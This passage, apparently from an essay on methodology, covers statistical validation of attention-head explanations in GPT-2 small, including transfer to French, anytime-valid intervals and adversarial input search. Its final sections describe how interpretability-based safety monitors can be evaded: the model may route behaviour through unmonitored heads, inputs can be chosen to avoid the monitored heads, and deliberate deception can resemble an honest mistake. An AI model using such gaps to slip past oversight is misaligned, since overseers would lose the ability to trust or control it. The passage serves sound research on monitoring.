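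In the strongest case, editing the activations along this direction had a larger effect than editing them along a random direction with similar geometry. But Eftekharizadeh found that a direction fitted the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 percent of the effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on which option the expert had chosen, and comparing against a random direction alone would not have shown this. Although the experiment tested directions, a researcher who selects heads by their scores could use the same control by scrambling the labels, repeating the selection, and measuring how well the resulting heads do.

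Asiaee's digit experiment shows why a high score needs a random baseline too. A simplified network with 256 randomly chosen units agreed with the original 95 percent of the time under mild interventions, and the statistical method certified agreement of at least 90 percent.

### The fixed explanation on a new kind of data

Before testing the English explanation on French sentences, the researcher has to settle on the list of heads, the patching direction and the score. If a poor French result leads the researcher to replace a head, the French sentences have helped produce the revised explanation, which then has to be tested on new sentences. Eftekharizadeh guards against this by dividing the data into three sets, one for developing the method, one for making the remaining choices, and one for a single final analysis.

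The test should run the English heads alone on French sentences, as in the transfer tests on rare and common words. It should also run the model on French sentences without those heads, to see whether they are necessary.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of tests needed to estimate an average score between 0 and 1. For a margin of error ε and a chance δ of missing the true average,

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

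For a margin of 0.05 and 95 percent confidence, the researcher needs ln(40) / 0.005 = 737.8, rounded up to 738, independent tests. If the test results average 0.90, the researcher can be 95 percent confident that the population average is between 0.85 and 0.95. Halving the margin takes four times as many tests, about 2,950. For five kinds of data with the original 0.05 margin, the researcher needs 1,060 tests on each kind to be 95 percent confident that all five intervals are right.

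These numbers apply only to the population that the researcher sampled. If all 738 sentences come from one French template, the researcher can't use the result to draw conclusions about a second template. Spreading the sentences over 15 templates helps, but for a claim about French templates in general, the sample size is then 15, not 738.

Each kind of data needs its own test, because mixing them can also hide a failure. Suppose 95 percent of the inputs are English and 5 percent are French, and the explanation scores 0.95 on English and 0 on French. The overall average is still about 0.90, even though the explanation fails completely on French.

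### Results that stay valid when researchers stop early

The figure of 738 assumes that the researcher chose the number of tests in advance. But researchers often check the results as they arrive and stop when the average looks good enough. Each check is another chance to stop on a lucky average, so the true confidence is below 95 percent.

Asiaee uses intervals that remain valid whenever the researcher stops testing. The simpler version divides the permitted 5 percent chance of error among all possible stopping points, giving later ones smaller shares. This widens the interval, so the margin after 738 tests is 0.109 instead of 0.05. Reducing it to 0.05 takes about 4,200 tests.

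The second version needs far fewer tests when the scores vary little. For each possible value m of the true average, it imagines a gambler who starts with one coin and bets against m. A test with score Y multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(Y − m)

where λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier scores. If m is the true average, the bets are fair, and the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 coins. When the gambler does reach 20 coins, the method rules out m with 95 percent confidence.

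Suppose every test scores 0.97 and the researcher wants to rule out an average of 0.90. With λ at 0.5, the largest bet Asiaee allows, each test multiplies the gambler's money by 1.035, and the gambler reaches 20 coins after 88 tests.

Asiaee applied both versions to circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The score was the share of the clean logit difference recovered by restoring the heads. The 13-head circuit averaged 0.972. The betting version certified a recovery of at least 0.90 after 102 tests, while the simpler version needed 1,875.

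The three name movers alone averaged 0.964 and took 110 tests. These heads write the answer to the output, so restoring their clean activations may just copy the answer into the corrupted run. If so, a certified score of 0.90 is weak evidence of how the model found the answer, which is the part of the explanation most likely to differ in French.

Asiaee's score also counts any recovery above 1 as 1, so a set of heads that restored much more than the clean logit difference would still get a perfect score. Asiaee acknowledges that the method certifies only an estimate for a given score and population, and does not establish that the explanation captures the causal structure.

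### Predictions made in advance

An explanation of what heads do should predict the result of an experiment nobody has run yet. Hu and colleagues recommend predicting where an effect will appear, which quantities will change, and which will stay about the same.

In the English explanation, the S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend less to the repeated name. The researcher could remove these heads while the model processes French sentences. Three accounts of what the heads do in French lead to different predictions about the result.

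| Account | Name movers' attention to the repeated name | Probability that the next word is a name |
|---|---|---|
| The heads suppress the repeated name, as in English | Rises | Stays about the same |
| The heads help to produce names in general | Stays about the same | Falls |
| The model does not use the heads in French | Stays the same | Stays the same |

A drop in accuracy alone would fit both of the first two accounts. Measuring attention and the probability of a name separates them.

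Backup heads would make the third result harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues note that how much these heads compensate for a disabled head varies between inputs, so a head could seem necessary in English and unnecessary in French even if the intact model uses it in both.

Neuroscientists faced a similar problem in research on mice. When they briefly silenced one side of a brain region that prepares movements, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both sides, it did not recover in the time available. The experiments showed that each side could maintain the activity and restore the other. A researcher studying attention heads could likewise remove the S-inhibition heads and their suspected replacements separately, then together.

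Researchers should write down their predictions and what would count as failure before seeing the results. Eftekharizadeh adds that a failed test supports only the conclusion "not established". If removing the heads has no effect in French, this does not prove that French uses a different mechanism, because the information may take a route the experiment did not disturb.

A successful prediction also needs checking. In Eftekharizadeh's study, one result in a fourth model met the criterion set in advance, but the intervention and its control changed the activations by different amounts, and the comparison changed two properties of the prompt at once. Eftekharizadeh reported that the result passed, disclosed both problems, and left the criterion unchanged.

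### Inputs that break the explanation

The tests so far mostly use randomly drawn inputs, so they are likely to miss rare failures such as those uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in prompts about kisses and necklaces. Finding such failures takes a deliberate search, but averaging its results with those from random inputs would make the explanation look worse than it is on typical inputs.

Asiaee solves this problem by weighting the tests. Suppose 1 percent of the planned interventions use activations from a prompt about a necklace, and the researcher suspects these cause failures. The researcher can draw 70 percent of the tests from the original plan and 30 percent from the necklace cases alone. Necklace cases then make up 30.7 percent of the tests. To compensate, each one gets a weight of 0.01/0.307, or about 0.03, while every other test gets a weight of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. The weighted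 average still estimates the original quantity, and the researcher has examined about 30 times as many suspicious cases.

This helps more with finding failures than with confirming that an explanation is good. A similar scheme raised the number of tests needed to certify 90 percent agreement from 64 to 131 for the simplified digit network with the most variable units.

If the search finds a failure, the researcher can narrow the claim to exclude such inputs, or revise the explanation and test it again on new data. A search that finds no failures is evidence only about the kinds of input it covered. For example, a search limited to unusual objects would have missed the failures caused by repeated names.

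### How much evidence different uses need

Someone who wants an idea for the next experiment needs little of this evidence. One patching study with a clearly stated population is enough to suggest that certain attention heads may matter in French text. If the suggestion is wrong, they will have wasted an experiment.

Editing a model requires more evidence, but much of it can come from testing the edited model. Suppose a developer removes three attention heads to stop a model from revealing home addresses. The developer can ask for addresses in English and French, in prose and in tables, and check whether other abilities have suffered. Without the tests in French and in tables, the developer wouldn't know if the edit worked only on English prose. The edit may be useful even if the explanation behind it is incomplete.

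A safety claim needs the most evidence, especially if it rests on the absence of activity. Suppose a monitor checks the heads that a model uses when it reveals an address, and reports no problem when they are inactive. The monitor is reliable only if the model has no other way to produce the address. The developer would therefore need to show that the heads are necessary for the behaviour, not just sufficient, on every kind of data the monitor covers, including when backup heads are available.

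An average score is also too weak for this purpose. If the monitor catches the behaviour in all of 738 random test cases, its true miss rate could still be as high as 40 in 10,000, at 95 percent confidence. Lowering this limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 random tests without a miss. Even then, the result would not apply when people deliberately choose inputs that avoid the monitored heads.

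Researchers who develop these methods warn against relying on them too heavily. Méloux and colleagues note that people increasingly propose using mechanistic interpretability for safety audits and regulatory compliance, and that unstable results can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety. Anani and colleagues caution that readers may mistake a certified circuit for a complete account of a model's behaviour, and recommend using certified circuits alongside other kinds of evaluation.

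### Data that nobody has tested

One could object that these tests can never be finished, because a model in public use receives questions in many languages and formats, and people will keep inventing new ones. If an explanation needs a separate test for each kind of data, nobody will ever be justified in relying on it.

Developers can limit their reliance on an explanation to the kinds of data on which it has been tested. If it has passed tests on English and French sentences, they can use it to support decisions about those sentences and refuse to rely on it for tables. *Position* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery separate from Lin and Liu's, proposes a standard form for such limits. Each explanation would come with a "mechanism card" that lists its assumptions and at least one test that could rule it out. When the data fit more than one explanation, researchers would state which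 explanations the evidence rules out and which remain possible.

Limiting an explanation to certain kinds of input works only if someone notices when other kinds appear. A developer could regularly sample inputs from actual use, sort them by kind, and repeat the transfer test. But ordinary inputs don't come with the matched corrupted prompts that patching needs, so people or another model would have to write them. The developer could instead remove the heads and check for the predicted effect, which avoids this work but tests less of the explanation.

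The intervals that allow stopping at any time are not ideal for such monitoring, because they assume that the population stays the same. Suppose an explanation averages 0.95 over 10,000 tests, and then users switch to a new format on which it averages 0.50. After 500 tests of the new format, the overall average is still 0.93. The developer would have to track each format and each period separately to notice the change.

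A monitor also cannot detect by itself that the model has started producing addresses through other heads. Detecting this requires an independent check of the model's behaviour, such as searching its output for addresses. Such a check is easy for addresses but much harder for behaviour like deliberately misleading the user, because the output may look the same as an honest mistake.
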